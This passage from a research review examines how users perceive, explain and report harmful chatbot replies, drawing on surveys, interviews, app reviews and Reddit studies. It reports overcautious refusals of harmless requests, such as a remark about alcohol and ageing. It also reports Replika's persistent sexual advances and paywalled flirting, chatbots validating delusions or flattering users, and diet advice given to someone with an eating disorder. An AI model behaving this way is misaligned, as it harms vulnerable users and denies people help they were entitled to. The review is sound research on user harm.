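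Conversations with factual errors had a higher average rating (3.57) than those with misinterpretations (2.80), the reverse of the 2023 order. Ojewale and colleagues think some students only partly noticed the errors. The students were also rating whole conversations, so one wrong citation might not have lowered a rating much. One student gave a 4 to a long exchange they described as inaccurate about 10% of the time.

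Spoken replies annoy users in other ways. A long answer, for example, is harder to skim when it is read aloud. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), 17.2% of users' comments on voice assistants were about long-winded replies and 13.2% were about misunderstood intent. Most of these comments expressed mild frustration.

Users' expectations have changed too. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for help on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum. Between January 2023 and November 2025, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26%, while the share saying it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. According to *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), negative reviews of one social chatbot often compared a new version with an older one, and complained of filtered content and worse conversation and memory.

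App-store reviews are less useful for studying individual replies. In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) analysed 17,012 reviews of six chatbots and found the most negativity in reviews about adverts, login problems, unreliable servers and subscription prices.

### Errors that drew no complaint

All of these studies depend on users saying what was wrong. An earlier study, *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021), measured how often users objected during the conversation. It studied Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot that people in the United States could talk to through Amazon's Alexa in 2019 and 2020. The chatbot used a small language model for chat about everyday life and feelings, and it made many mistakes. For example, when one user said that their cat had thrown up on the couch, it asked whether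 they had got a new cat.

An annotator checked 100 random replies without seeing how the user had reacted, and found errors in 53. Users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only 8 of those 53. Some of the other users patiently explained everyday things to the chatbot, such as what cleaning a room involves.

The researchers then collected 100 examples of each of eight kinds of dissatisfied message and compared them with the random sample. Users tolerated repetition least. It was linked to six kinds of reaction, including swearing and ending the conversation. Users tended to ask for clarification after unclear replies, criticize insulting ones, and say that the chatbot had misheard them when it ignored them or referred to things they hadn't said. Logical errors, like the question about the cat, weren't significantly linked to any kind of complaint. See and Manning suggest that such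 replies are at least on topic, so the conversation can continue.

Offensive language and objections to personal questions depended more on the user than on the chatbot's error. See and Manning found no significant overall link between chatbot errors and offensive language, which they define as obscene or abusive words from the user. They note that some people are abusive out of curiosity, to test the machine. Some users talked freely about their feelings, while others found questions too personal and answered "What are you up to today?" by asking whether the chatbot was spying on them. Questions about emotions and living situations drew the most such objections.

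Users' reactions also depended on how the chatbot had handled their earlier complaints. Chirpy Cardinal was supposed to detect dissatisfaction and apologise, change the subject or stop, but it sometimes failed to detect it and carried on. Users whose complaints it had missed were more likely to respond to its next error with criticism, abuse or a privacy objection, or by leaving. They were also more likely to be abusive after a good reply. See and Manning conclude that unaddressed dissatisfaction escalates. That is plausible, but irritable people may complain more at every stage, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. In either case, an angry response may have little to do with the reply just before it.

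Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT can be equally hard to detect in what people type. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used the English conversations from Kim and colleagues' data to test whether programs could pick out the messages that followed a disappointing reply. On their measure, random guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect program 100%. The best program scored 33%, and one given only ChatGPT's reply, without the user's reaction, scored 32%. One dissatisfied user had asked for an Instagram bio and then typed only "SHORTER", which could just as well be an ordinary request for an edit.

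### When a refusal hurts

Users give most unhelpful replies low ratings and move on. Refusals are harder to classify because one person can find a refusal annoying while another feels rejected by the same words.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. They counted changing the subject as a refusal, as well as declining outright.

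In the survey, professionals and users read accounts of refusals and rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals averaged 4.07 and users 3.64, so neither group was far from neutral. Together, the groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) as better than the short-term ones (3.49). The accounts came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly post bad experiences, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves.

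The interviews explain more. Tang and colleagues divide the experience of a refusal into five phases, and people could feel rejected in any of the last four:

- Expectations: before any refusal, users decide what the chatbot is for. One had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, and was furious when it wouldn't discuss something. Another considered it a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't take their side in an online quarrel.
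- The trigger: the chatbot misjudges what the user wants. A man remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt that it was no longer on his side, and began to worry about what would happen to his information.
- The wording: a warm voice suddenly turns impersonal. One woman felt ashamed, as if she had said something wrong. She nevertheless came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she could at least tell what was happening.
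- The referral: the chatbot recommends help that the user can't or won't use. The same woman was wary of 988, the US crisis line, because a call can bring the police to the door. She also found advice to take a walk outside insensitive to disabled people.
- The aftermath: the user accepts the refusal, tries another chatbot or gives up.

In this report's terms, the reply to the man's remark about alcohol was unhelpful, and it became a perceived harm once he felt watched. The professionals thought people already in distress were at the greatest risk. One said a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

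Even so, the professionals generally supported referring people to human care. They argued that a chatbot can't observe someone's mood as a clinician can, and that nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret its answer. One acknowledged that a refusal might feel like abandonment, but said any other reply could also be misread and thought deferring to a human was the safest default. Suicide is also irreversible, which makes it a more serious risk than hurt feelings.

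User ratings are a poor test of this argument. Users notice the inconvenience of a refusal immediately, but they can't see any harm it prevented. Kim and colleagues found that participants disliked refusals about as much as unethical content, and inferred that refusing may not reduce overall dissatisfaction. That comparison is based on only four complaints about unethical content. It also doesn't account for the main purpose of a refusal, which is to prevent harm to the user or someone else, even if the user is displeased.

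The case for refusing is much weaker when the chatbot has misjudged the risk. Declining to discuss alcohol and ageing, for example, protected nobody. Both groups therefore wanted chatbots to find out more before refusing. Clinicians do this by asking whether a suicidal person has a plan and the means to carry it out, and they respond more strongly as the danger rises. The users also suggested that a chatbot should attribute a refusal to its own limits and let people keep talking. One professional proposed asking whether the person would rather call 988 or text a crisis line, which gives them a choice. Tang and colleagues collected these ideas but did not test them.

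Some users changed their minds about a refusal. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided it had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The user who had felt betrayed also came to accept the refusal as a safety measure, but "still felt like nobody could help me".

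## What do users call harmful, and how do they explain it?

Some users say a chatbot hurt them by refusing a request. Others blame a diet plan, a relentlessly cheerful answer or a flirtatious message. Many of these replies would not trouble a different user, so researchers ask about the person and the situation as well as the wording of the reply.

### Behaviours, impacts and contexts

*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people between July and September 2024. Almost all were recruited through UserTesting, a website that pays people to give feedback on products. Those recruits had to be adults in the United States who had experienced mental health problems and had suffered a negative psychological effect from using a chatbot. The results therefore describe what such harm is like but can't show how many users it affects.

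Each person could describe up to three incidents, explaining the circumstances, what the chatbot did, how it affected them and for how long. The researchers kept 290 accounts from 279 people. Most (70%) concerned ChatGPT, and in 56% the person had wanted advice. About half the accounts described an effect that interfered with daily life. Effects typically lasted days or weeks, but in 4% of accounts they lasted more than a year.

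Two of the researchers drafted categories from about a quarter of the accounts. Four of the researchers then tested the categories against further examples, merging and splitting categories until they agreed on a final version. Seven advisers with experience of mental health problems looked for gaps. The resulting taxonomy, or classification scheme, has three parts.

| Part | Categories | How they divide |
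|---|---|---|
| AI behaviours | 19 | Harmful or inappropriate content (7), manipulation and psychological control (3), violations of trust and safety (3), inappropriate delivery (6) |
| Negative psychological impacts | 21 | Relationship with the AI (5), negative emotions (5), the user's behaviour (4), identity and self-perception (4), psychological safety (2), mental health conditions (1) |
| Contexts | 15 | The individual's background (5), psychological context (5), the purpose and setting of use (5) |

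One participant's account links context, chatbot behaviour and impact. The participant had an eating disorder and felt overwhelmed by events in their life. The chatbot gave them diet plans and calorie information, a behaviour the taxonomy classes as a harmful suggestion. The participant said this encouraged them to restrict their eating further, and that following the advice led to self-harm. The taxonomy classes this impact as physiological harm. Someone without an eating disorder might have found the same diet plans useful.

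Bad advice can also make users lose trust in chatbots. Another participant asked for guidance after an argument with their mother, and the chatbot suggested moving out or calling the police. The participant concluded that nobody should trust advice from chatbots. The taxonomy counts that as harm too, under "erosion of trust", although losing trust in a source of bad advice seems healthy.

The paper also includes longer stories about fictional users called John, Leah, Jane and Raj. The researchers composed these stories from several people's answers to show how behaviours, impacts and contexts can combine.

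### Harm in the manner of a reply

Nine of the 19 behaviours concern the chatbot's manner. Six are kinds of inappropriate delivery and three are kinds of manipulation. A filter for forbidden content would miss most of them. For example, one participant wanted to know how to ask a roommate to move out. The chatbot answered bluntly without asking about the situation, and the participant felt it showed little empathy.

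Some complaints about the chatbot's manner contradict each other. One person said the chatbot had implied that their mental health condition made them a "lost cause", while another was frustrated that it was cheerful and dismissive about a problem with a friend. A user who wanted help with anxiety found ChatGPT too robotic. Another felt as if they were talking to a friend, which left them emotionally attached and uneasy afterwards. A warmer chatbot might have helped the user who found it robotic but made things worse for the one who became attached.

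The manipulation category covers replies in which the chatbot pushes its version of events on the user. One participant had heard noises at home, and the chatbot suggested a connection with their past schizophrenia. The participant felt they could no longer trust their senses, even though a doctor had told them their case was mild. A doctor might have raised the same possibility, but could have asked about the noises first and noticed how the patient reacted.

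The same category includes flattery, which is called "over-accommodation". One user described a chatbot that repeatedly apologised and gave a completely different answer each time it was asked the same question. This sycophancy was fairly mild, and the user noticed it because the answers were inconsistent. The flattery in Reply C, which told the user in the medication example that they knew their body best, would be harder to notice.

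A chatbot's content filter can cause offence. One participant asked about the treatment of enslaved Black women, and the chatbot flagged the question as inappropriate. The participant took this to mean that the women's history deserved less attention, and experienced the filter as a form of discrimination, although the company presumably meant it to prevent racist content.

### Advances that users couldn't stop

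Replika is a companion app in which a chatbot acts as the user's friend, partner or relative. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of it, posted on Google's app store between September 2017 and October 2023, for *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*. They removed very short and very long reviews, then used a program to pick out negative ones, leaving 35,105 reviews.

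OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment. Human annotators checked the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800 for detailed study. Apart from a test sample of 500, nobody checked the negative reviews for complaints the model had missed.

The table shows what the 800 reviews described. A review could fall into more than one category.

| Complaint | Share of reviews |
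|---|---|
| Persistent sexual behaviour, often after the user objected | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 13.2% |
| Flirting or sexual content used to sell a subscription | 11.6% |
| Safety controls that didn't work | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour early in the conversation | 9.9% |
| Uncomfortable role-play | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 39.6% |

Users tried to stop the chatbot's advances by saying "no" and "stop", mentioning that they had a partner, and choosing non-romantic settings for the relationship. One selected "brother" to avoid being hit on, but the chatbot flirted anyway. Another complained that it kept trying to start a relationship no matter how often they downvoted its messages.

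Some users then uninstalled the app, asked for a refund or appealed to the developers in their reviews. They described the chatbot as creepy, weird or disgusting, and a few reported panic attacks or sleepless nights. One had downloaded Replika to help with anxiety and said it had traumatised them. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors. They expressed disgust more often than fear.

Some people who had paid for the "Romantic Partner" setting still complained that the chatbot went further than they wanted. Others objected more to the sales technique than to the sexual content itself. The chatbot sent a blurred sexual photo, and the app asked for money to reveal it. To judge these messages, an outside reader would need to know which setting the user had chosen and what they had already refused.

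Privacy and the safety of minors came up in 111 reviews (13.9%). Some users said the chatbot had claimed to be watching them through their camera or to have recorded a video of them. Namvarpour and colleagues think these claims were probably hallucinations. Users were still frightened, and they had no easy way to check whether the claims were true.

Complaints about sexual harassment fell after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. This suggests that product decisions had contributed to the problem, although media coverage at the time may also have affected what reviewers wrote.

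### Advice that doesn't fit the person

In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2025) watched people use a chatbot during an interview, whereas Replika's reviewers were mostly complaining about a product they had used at home. The researchers built the chatbot, Zenny, on OpenAI's GPT-4o to help people manage depression. They interviewed 17 people in the United States who said a clinician had diagnosed them with depression.

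Each participant spent about an hour in a video call and used Zenny for up to four tasks: setting small goals, telling a trusted person about their depression, leaving the house more often and finding a new therapist. They could also ask their own questions. The researchers had tested Zenny's replies beforehand and left out suicidal crises for the participants' safety.

Most participants liked Zenny. One compared it to having a peer supporter in your pocket, and another appreciated being able to talk without fear of judgement. Their criticisms were mostly about advice that was reasonable in general but no use to them. Zenny told one participant to stay active, but fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, limited how active they could be. It advised another to look for a therapist on their insurer's website, but in their experience the company just listed whoever was in its network.

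One participant, who had borderline personality disorder, recalled a more serious error. When she asked ChatGPT how many people with the condition die by suicide, it gave a figure of around 80%. The figure was wrong, and she suspected it had confused attempts with deaths. Such an error could frighten someone with the diagnosis far more than it would a student writing an essay.

Participants also felt the lack of human concern. One said that depression is isolating, so it matters when another person says they are worried and asks how to help. She thought a chatbot could provide information but not that kind of concern. Her complaint differs from the survey complaints about emotional insensitivity because better wording wouldn't satisfy her.

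Several people suggested that Zenny should ask questions before giving advice. One participant disliked its suggestions of yoga and stretching, told it to ask about their hobbies, and got better ideas. This participant said they would trust advice more from a chatbot that had first got to know them, even if the advice was the same.

But this would require people to reveal more, and seven participants were worried about privacy. Some already used private browsing or email addresses that didn't identify them. One said she would ask a chatbot only general questions and leave out details of traumatic experiences, which would make the advice less likely to fit. The researchers call this problem the "personalization-privacy dilemma". They doubt that vague questions offer much protection, since a chatbot may infer a person's condition from the kind of questions they ask.

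### Attachment and loss

An hour with Zenny was too short for anyone to become dependent on it, but people who use AI companions for months describe harms that develop along with their affection. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such harms in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. About 62% of the posts came from a community devoted to Replika.

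Using Llama 3.3, a Meta language model, the researchers found 8,207 passages in which people described an exchange with an AI companion. They also had the model complete the sentence "the post's author was harmed by the AI because the AI …", or return "none" if there was no harm. This produced 10,852 harm sentences, and a matching instruction about benefits produced 11,245. Both totals are larger than the number of exchanges, so they count statements, not people or separate incidents.

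To check the results, the researchers sampled 40 exchanges, each paired with the model's harm sentence, and hired six annotators to say whether each sentence was correct. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77 across this task and a related one on signs of addiction. The model's harm sentences were accurate in 93% of cases.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only 40 examples, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. The annotators accepted or rejected finished sentences, which can reveal invented harms but not harms the model left out. They were also outside readers, so they could judge whether a sentence matched the text but not whether the person who wrote the post felt harmed.

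Agarwal and colleagues sorted the harm sentences into eight themes and compared them across ten companion roles. In about two-thirds of the exchanges, the companion was a friend or romantic partner. Emotional distress was the most widespread harm. Boundary violations and damage to relationships were more typical of intimate roles, while people who treated the AI as a coach, guardian or caretaker more often described unsafe or controlling behaviour.

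The model also labelled signs of behavioural addiction. It labelled 25% of exchanges with "coaches" as showing disruption to daily life, a higher share than for most other roles. This may be because people whose lives are already in disarray look for a coach. The addiction labels were 80% accurate, which makes them less reliable than the harm sentences.

Reports of dependence are easier to find in communities that exist to discuss it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) collected 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction and used language models to assign posts a main theme. Addiction, dependency and the displacement of human relationships were the main theme of 176 posts, and relapse and recovery of another 153. Only 56 were mainly about harmful replies or damage to mental health, and 20 about privacy and control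 of accounts. These counts reflect why people join the two communities more than how common each harm is.

Some users were hurt when the companion changed or disappeared. Zhu and colleagues mention a post by someone who had long depended on an AI emotionally and was distressed when the platform changed. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a post about anxiety after ChatGPT stopped taking part in romantic role-play. In the Replika study, 20 reviews included complaints that the app used to be better, and one long-standing user said it was painful to watch a "therapy bot" turn sexual.

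Changing a companion can therefore help some users and hurt others. Restricting erotic role-play protected Replika users who had never wanted it, but a similar change to ChatGPT took something away from users who did want it. Those ChatGPT users would find it hard to trace the harm to a single reply. They could give the first refusal a thumbs-down, but they are really objecting to the loss of the companion they knew.

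### The kinds of harm compared

The table compares the harms people described in the four main sets of accounts. Posts from Zhu and colleagues' study appear in the last column where they add something. A dash means the study did not report that kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Survey by Chandra and colleagues | Replika reviews studied by Namvarpour and colleagues | Depression interviews by Yoo and colleagues | Companion posts studied by Agarwal and colleagues |
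|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or dangerous advice | Diet plans for a person with an eating disorder | – | A false suicide statistic from ChatGPT; exercise advice that ignored fibromyalgia | Safety concerns, mainly about coaches, guardians and caretakers |
| Emotional insensitivity | Blunt, robotic, gloomy or overly cheerful replies | A "romantic" selfie sent to a user who was upset about a boyfriend | No genuine human concern | Emotional distress and miscommunication |
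| Sexual or violent content | Blurred photos and sound clips from Replika | The subject of all 800 reviews | – | Boundary violations in intimate roles |
| Privacy threats | A feeling of being watched despite privacy settings | Claims to be watching through the camera | Fear that companies would sell or leak sensitive information | 20 posts in Zhu and colleagues' study |
| Manipulation | Replies that made users doubt their memory or senses | Flirting followed by a request for payment | – | Emotional manipulation, reported across roles |
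| Dependence | Attachment, over-reliance and a preference for AI over people | One user kept the app for anxiety despite finding it creepy | A risk that the researchers foresaw | Attachment and inability to quit; 176 posts in Zhu and colleagues' study |
| Loss of the companion | No separate category | Regret for an earlier, more supportive version | – | Anxiety after romantic role-play stopped |

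Privacy problems and emotional insensitivity appear in settings as different as a companion app and a carefully tested research chatbot, so they are unlikely to be specific to one product. The absence of a harm from a study is less informative, because it mostly follows from how the researchers chose their material. Namvarpour and colleagues kept only complaints about sexual behaviour, so they would have discarded a review that complained only of bad medical advice. Yoo and colleagues could hardly have observed the loss of a companion, because their participants had met the chatbot only an hour earlier.

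The same word can also mean different things. In the Replika reviews, "manipulation" often refers to a sales technique, which users blamed on the company. In the survey, it refers to replies that undermined a person's confidence in their own judgement. A combined count would be less useful than separate ones, since a company would need to fix the two problems in different ways.

### Who chose the word "harm"?

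In some of these studies, users said that a chatbot had hurt them. In others, the researchers judged that what users described was harmful. Only the first kind of study strictly provides evidence of perceived harm.

Chandra and colleagues recruited only people who had experienced a negative psychological impact, so participants had already accepted that description of events. They first told the story in their own words, then chose from ready-made lists of 15 behaviours and 12 impacts. The lists included "Gaslighting", "Dehumanization" and "Loss of individuality", the last of which became a category in the final taxonomy. Without these lists, a participant might have said only that the chatbot had ignored what they needed.

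The Replika study labels reviews as "harassment" using the researchers' definition, which covers unwelcome sexual behaviour online that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. One reviewer called their experience "true harassment", but many others wrote only that the chatbot was weird or kept turning sexual. The definition fits most of the examples well, but the 800 reviews include many from people who did not call themselves victims of harassment.

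Yoo and colleagues went further beyond what people had said, deriving a list of "potential harms" from what participants valued in a chatbot. For example, participants valued emotional support, so the researchers listed over-reliance and social isolation as risks. They also listed failures in a crisis, although they had kept crises out of the scenarios. These warnings are sensible, but they are experts' predictions. One participant said that the chatbot, Zenny, didn't replace a human being but was very helpful.

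The labels are least closely tied to users' own views in the companion posts. One person wrote that they had sent their AI partner a picture of a burrito and were now blushing and "completely distracted at work". The model listed both a benefit, that the AI had lifted their mood, and a harm, that it had distracted them at work, though the writer sounds delighted. Agarwal and colleagues call the harms self-reported, but they told the model to look for implicit risks as well as explicit ones, and they supplied the words "was harmed by the AI" themselves.

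Clinicians may have good reason to apply a label that the person affected would reject. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to The Human Line Project, a support group. The people affected wrote 95, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the other 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports described delusional beliefs, and that in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the beliefs.

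The raters had only the written reports and agreed only moderately about whether delusions were present (a kappa of 0.52). The form's wording may also have influenced the results. It included a direct question to relatives and friends about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme (47 of the 102 reports). It also listed "Isolation" among the harms they could tick, and 57% of all reports mentioned isolation.

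Someone with a delusion is unlikely to report it as one, so a study that relied only on users' own labels would miss some of the most serious cases. Researchers can avoid confusion by recording the user's words and the expert's label separately. They would then record the burrito post as coming from a happy user with a possible distraction problem.

### What an explanation adds to a rating

One participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues revealed an eating disorder when explaining what was wrong with a chatbot's diet plan. Without that explanation, neither the company nor an outside reader could have understood the problem, because a thumbs-down could also mean that the recipes were dull. Other accounts in the survey show how a user's circumstances can make an ordinary failing serious. One person who was looking for work asked for help with a résumé, and the chatbot left out important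 information. They said this triggered a depressive episode with suicidal thoughts that lasted for days. On a typical feedback menu, the only suitable reason would have been something like "incomplete".

The time and place can matter too. A participant who had finished therapy asked for help with alcohol abuse at night, when they were most tempted to drink, while going through withdrawal. The chatbot referred them to a suicide hotline, and they felt unrecognised and foolish for having asked. Someone reading only the reply might see it as a cautious recommendation to get professional help.

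Explanations also show what people expected, which a thumbs-down rating doesn't. A Replika user who chose "brother" and one who chose "Romantic Partner" could object to the same message, the first because he wanted no flirting at all and the second because he wanted less. The first would need the relationship setting to work, while the second would need a way to set limits within a romance.

What users did next helps show how far the harm went. The survey participant with the eating disorder followed the chatbot's advice, while the one who had argued with their mother decided not to trust it. Another stopped using AI for a while after an offensive reply. One became more anxious after discussing a personal matter with a chatbot, then realised they should talk to other people about such things. A single score for that conversation would have to combine a real harm with a useful lesson.

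Explanations can also describe effects that appear too late for an immediate rating. In 14% of the survey accounts, people said they felt the impact only after some time. These users might well have given the reply a thumbs-up when they first read it.

These explanations are still people's own theories about what caused their distress. The job seeker's depressive episode may have had several causes, including the search for work, and a survey can't establish whether a better résumé would have prevented it. But a researcher could use the account to look into what the chatbot left out, how the person felt beforehand and how soon their mood changed. When the seven advisers in Chandra and colleagues' study discussed an invented user called Alex, one said that Alex should tell the chatbot how its reply had been unhelpful, not just that it was.

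## How much harm gets reported, and by whom?

Researchers learned about the eating-disorder diet plan and the incomplete résumé by paying people to describe chatbot replies that had hurt them. In everyday use, nobody asks users about such replies, so they have to find a button or form, decide that complaining is worth the trouble and, in many cases, share a private conversation. The number of complaints a company receives therefore depends on how readily its users complain as well as on its chatbot's faults.

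### Who uses the feedback buttons?

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76.0% had given a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 62.9% had told ChatGPT whether a regenerated reply was better than the original. Only 29.0% had written a comment.

These figures are almost certainly too high for ChatGPT users in general. Cooper and Zafiroglu advertised the survey on social media and on forums popular with active ChatGPT users. They found other participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and screened them with questions about chatbot use and feedback. About 41% of the sample had used AI or data-science tools in earnest before ChatGPT, and 21% had worked in the field. The researchers warn that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users, or even the users who give feedback.

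The percentages also count people, so someone who pressed thumbs-down once in six months counts as much as someone who rates every answer. This helps explain how most people in a survey can have used the buttons even though users of the developers' chat tool studied in *Reading Between the Lines* rated fewer than 1% of turns. Just over half of the survey respondents who had used the buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. People may overestimate how often they do this, and the researchers had no logs to check their answers against.

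The researchers asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote the latest one. People could tick several motives, and those who did then chose a main one. Each motive got one point every time someone ticked it and two more every time it was the main reason. "To contribute to AI development" scored 159 points. Expressing social or ethical concerns scored 32, the lowest of any named motive, so at most 32 people ticked it. The score was this low even though OpenAI had asked for feedback about harmful replies when it launched ChatGPT, and a competition had offered $500 in credits for reports that included risks and harms.

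Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the feedback features steers people towards comments about performance. They may be right, but it's also possible that few of these users had received a harmful reply. About 71% of all respondents used ChatGPT to answer specific questions, and only 21% used it for personal advice or emotional support. The wording of the motives matters too, because someone frightened by a reply might tick "use-case specific feedback" rather than describe their comment as a social or ethical concern about ChatGPT.

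Another 78 people explained why they had given no feedback. The most common reason, given by 27, was that they didn't know they could. Twenty-one lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied with ChatGPT. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback wouldn't lead to improvements.

Daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments, though both associations were weak. The company may therefore get the least feedback from newcomers, whose reports it most needs if they are also the people most likely to trust a bad answer.

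Only 17 of the 152 users who wrote comments had heard back from OpenAI, so users had little reason to think anyone was reading their feedback. They also couldn't change feedback after submitting it, so someone who relapsed after giving Reply C a thumbs-up couldn't have withdrawn the rating.

### Complaints made to the chatbot itself

Many users complain in their next message without using the feedback buttons. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. They had GPT-4 look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction in 148,715 conversations where the user had written more than once.

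GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. The researchers report that about 12.8% of the conversations contained feedback. That figure adds the two groups together, so it is slightly too high if some conversations contained both. GPT-4 agreed fairly well with human experts on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) but only moderately on dissatisfaction (0.50).

Other researchers got very different results from the same collection. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found that the user's second message contained feedback in 30 of them.

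The estimates vary so widely partly because the researchers defined feedback differently. Liu and colleagues, for example, counted requests for missing information as negative feedback, and such requests are very common. Automated labeling also misses a lot of feedback. A smaller OpenAI model found only 36% of the feedback Liu and colleagues had marked by hand in the same conversations. A figure such as "13% of conversations contain feedback" therefore means little without the definition and the method.

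None of these figures is an estimate of harm. Shi and colleagues' signs of dissatisfaction include factual errors, ignored instructions, insufficient detail and poor style, but none is specifically about harm. If a user wrote that a reply had made their panic attack worse, GPT-4 would probably have labelled the message "negative feedback", the same label it would have given a complaint that a poem was dull.

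### Why people don't explain what went wrong

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for half an hour each to find out why users' feedback is so often vague. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities who used chatbots for coding, research and writing. The other five, including teachers and retired people, mostly asked for things like medical help, clothing recommendations and general facts.

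When a conversation went wrong, people usually repeated or rephrased the request. One person admitted doing so "out of sheer laziness". Others started a new chat, tried another chatbot or finished the job themselves. Inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, because they didn't know they could correct the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues describe four barriers to good feedback. In each, a fault in the chatbot's replies makes the user less willing or able to help it improve:

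- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the task. The user gets tired of repeating the goal and starts again or leaves.
- Verifiability: the chatbot invents facts or sources. Checking everything takes too long, so the user skims the answer and accepts it.
- Communication: the chatbot doesn't ask what an unclear request means. The user knows something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- Informativeness: the chatbot leaves things out or makes changes nobody asked for. The user answers with something as brief as "try again".

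The researchers analysed the interviews using four rules of cooperative conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice: be relevant, be truthful, be clear, and say neither too much nor too little. Each barrier corresponds to one rule, so the total of four reflects Grice's rules as much as the interviews. The scheme works well for someone trying to fix an essay, but it has no obvious place for someone who is ashamed of what they asked or doesn't want a company to read it.

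The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with extra tools. Users can highlight a passage and attach a comment, or undo a step without losing the conversation. If they can't say what is wrong, they can open a panel called a "huddle", where the model asks questions until the complaint is specific. Other tools suggest clearer wording, save instructions that users often repeat, explain how the model interpreted a request, and show two versions side by side.

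Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application or a plan to improve their neighbourhood, using ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other. They spent at least 20 minutes on each task. The researchers then coded every message that judged or corrected an earlier reply.

| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32.5% | 58.4% |
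| Specific enough to act on | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clearly worded | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. Participants felt that FeedbackGPT had helped them express themselves, but they still wrote things like "Need one more version". The difference in length probably overstates how much more they typed, because FeedbackGPT automatically added highlighted passages to their messages, which may account for some of the extra characters.

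Better feedback took more effort, and participants noticed little benefit. They rated the finished text 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and rated their own productivity almost the same with both. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

The test is therefore good evidence that an interface can get more precise comments from people who are already willing to comment. The participants were volunteers who knew chatbots well, and they had to give feedback to finish the task. Someone upset by a chatbot can close the window. The huddle might help them work out what was wrong with a reply, but only if they were willing to keep talking to the same chatbot.

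### Surveys that ask about harm directly

A survey can reach people who never complained. *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 499 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific in February 2025. All had used a language model and said they had an ongoing mental health condition. About 49% used language models for mental health support.

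Nine percent of participants said they had received a "harmful or inappropriate" response. Of these, 54.5% said the response was factually incorrect, 45.5% called it dismissive or minimising, and 41% found it offensive or insensitive. Four participants said a chatbot had encouraged harmful behaviour. One person had asked a detailed question during a panic attack and received negative information that made the symptoms worse.

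The researchers' online summary doesn't make clear whether the 9% refers to all 499 participants (about 44 people) or to the roughly 243 who used chatbots for support (about 22 people). The summary also gives a figure of 2.9% for "problematic responses" without explaining how these differ from harmful or inappropriate ones. The 9% is not strictly a rate of perceived harm, because "inappropriate" covers much milder things than "harmful". In the same survey, 63% of the people who used chatbots for support said their mental health had improved.

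Polling for the charity Mental Health UK produced more alarming results. *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 11% of people who had used chatbots for such support said they had received harmful information about suicide, 9% said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions.

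Surprisingly, only 11% said chatbots had made them more anxious or depressed, which one would expect to be far more common than psychosis. Some respondents may have ticked only the most serious effect, or may have understood "symptoms of psychosis" loosely. Careless answers could also have inflated the figures, because even a few people ticking boxes at random can make a rare experience look common.

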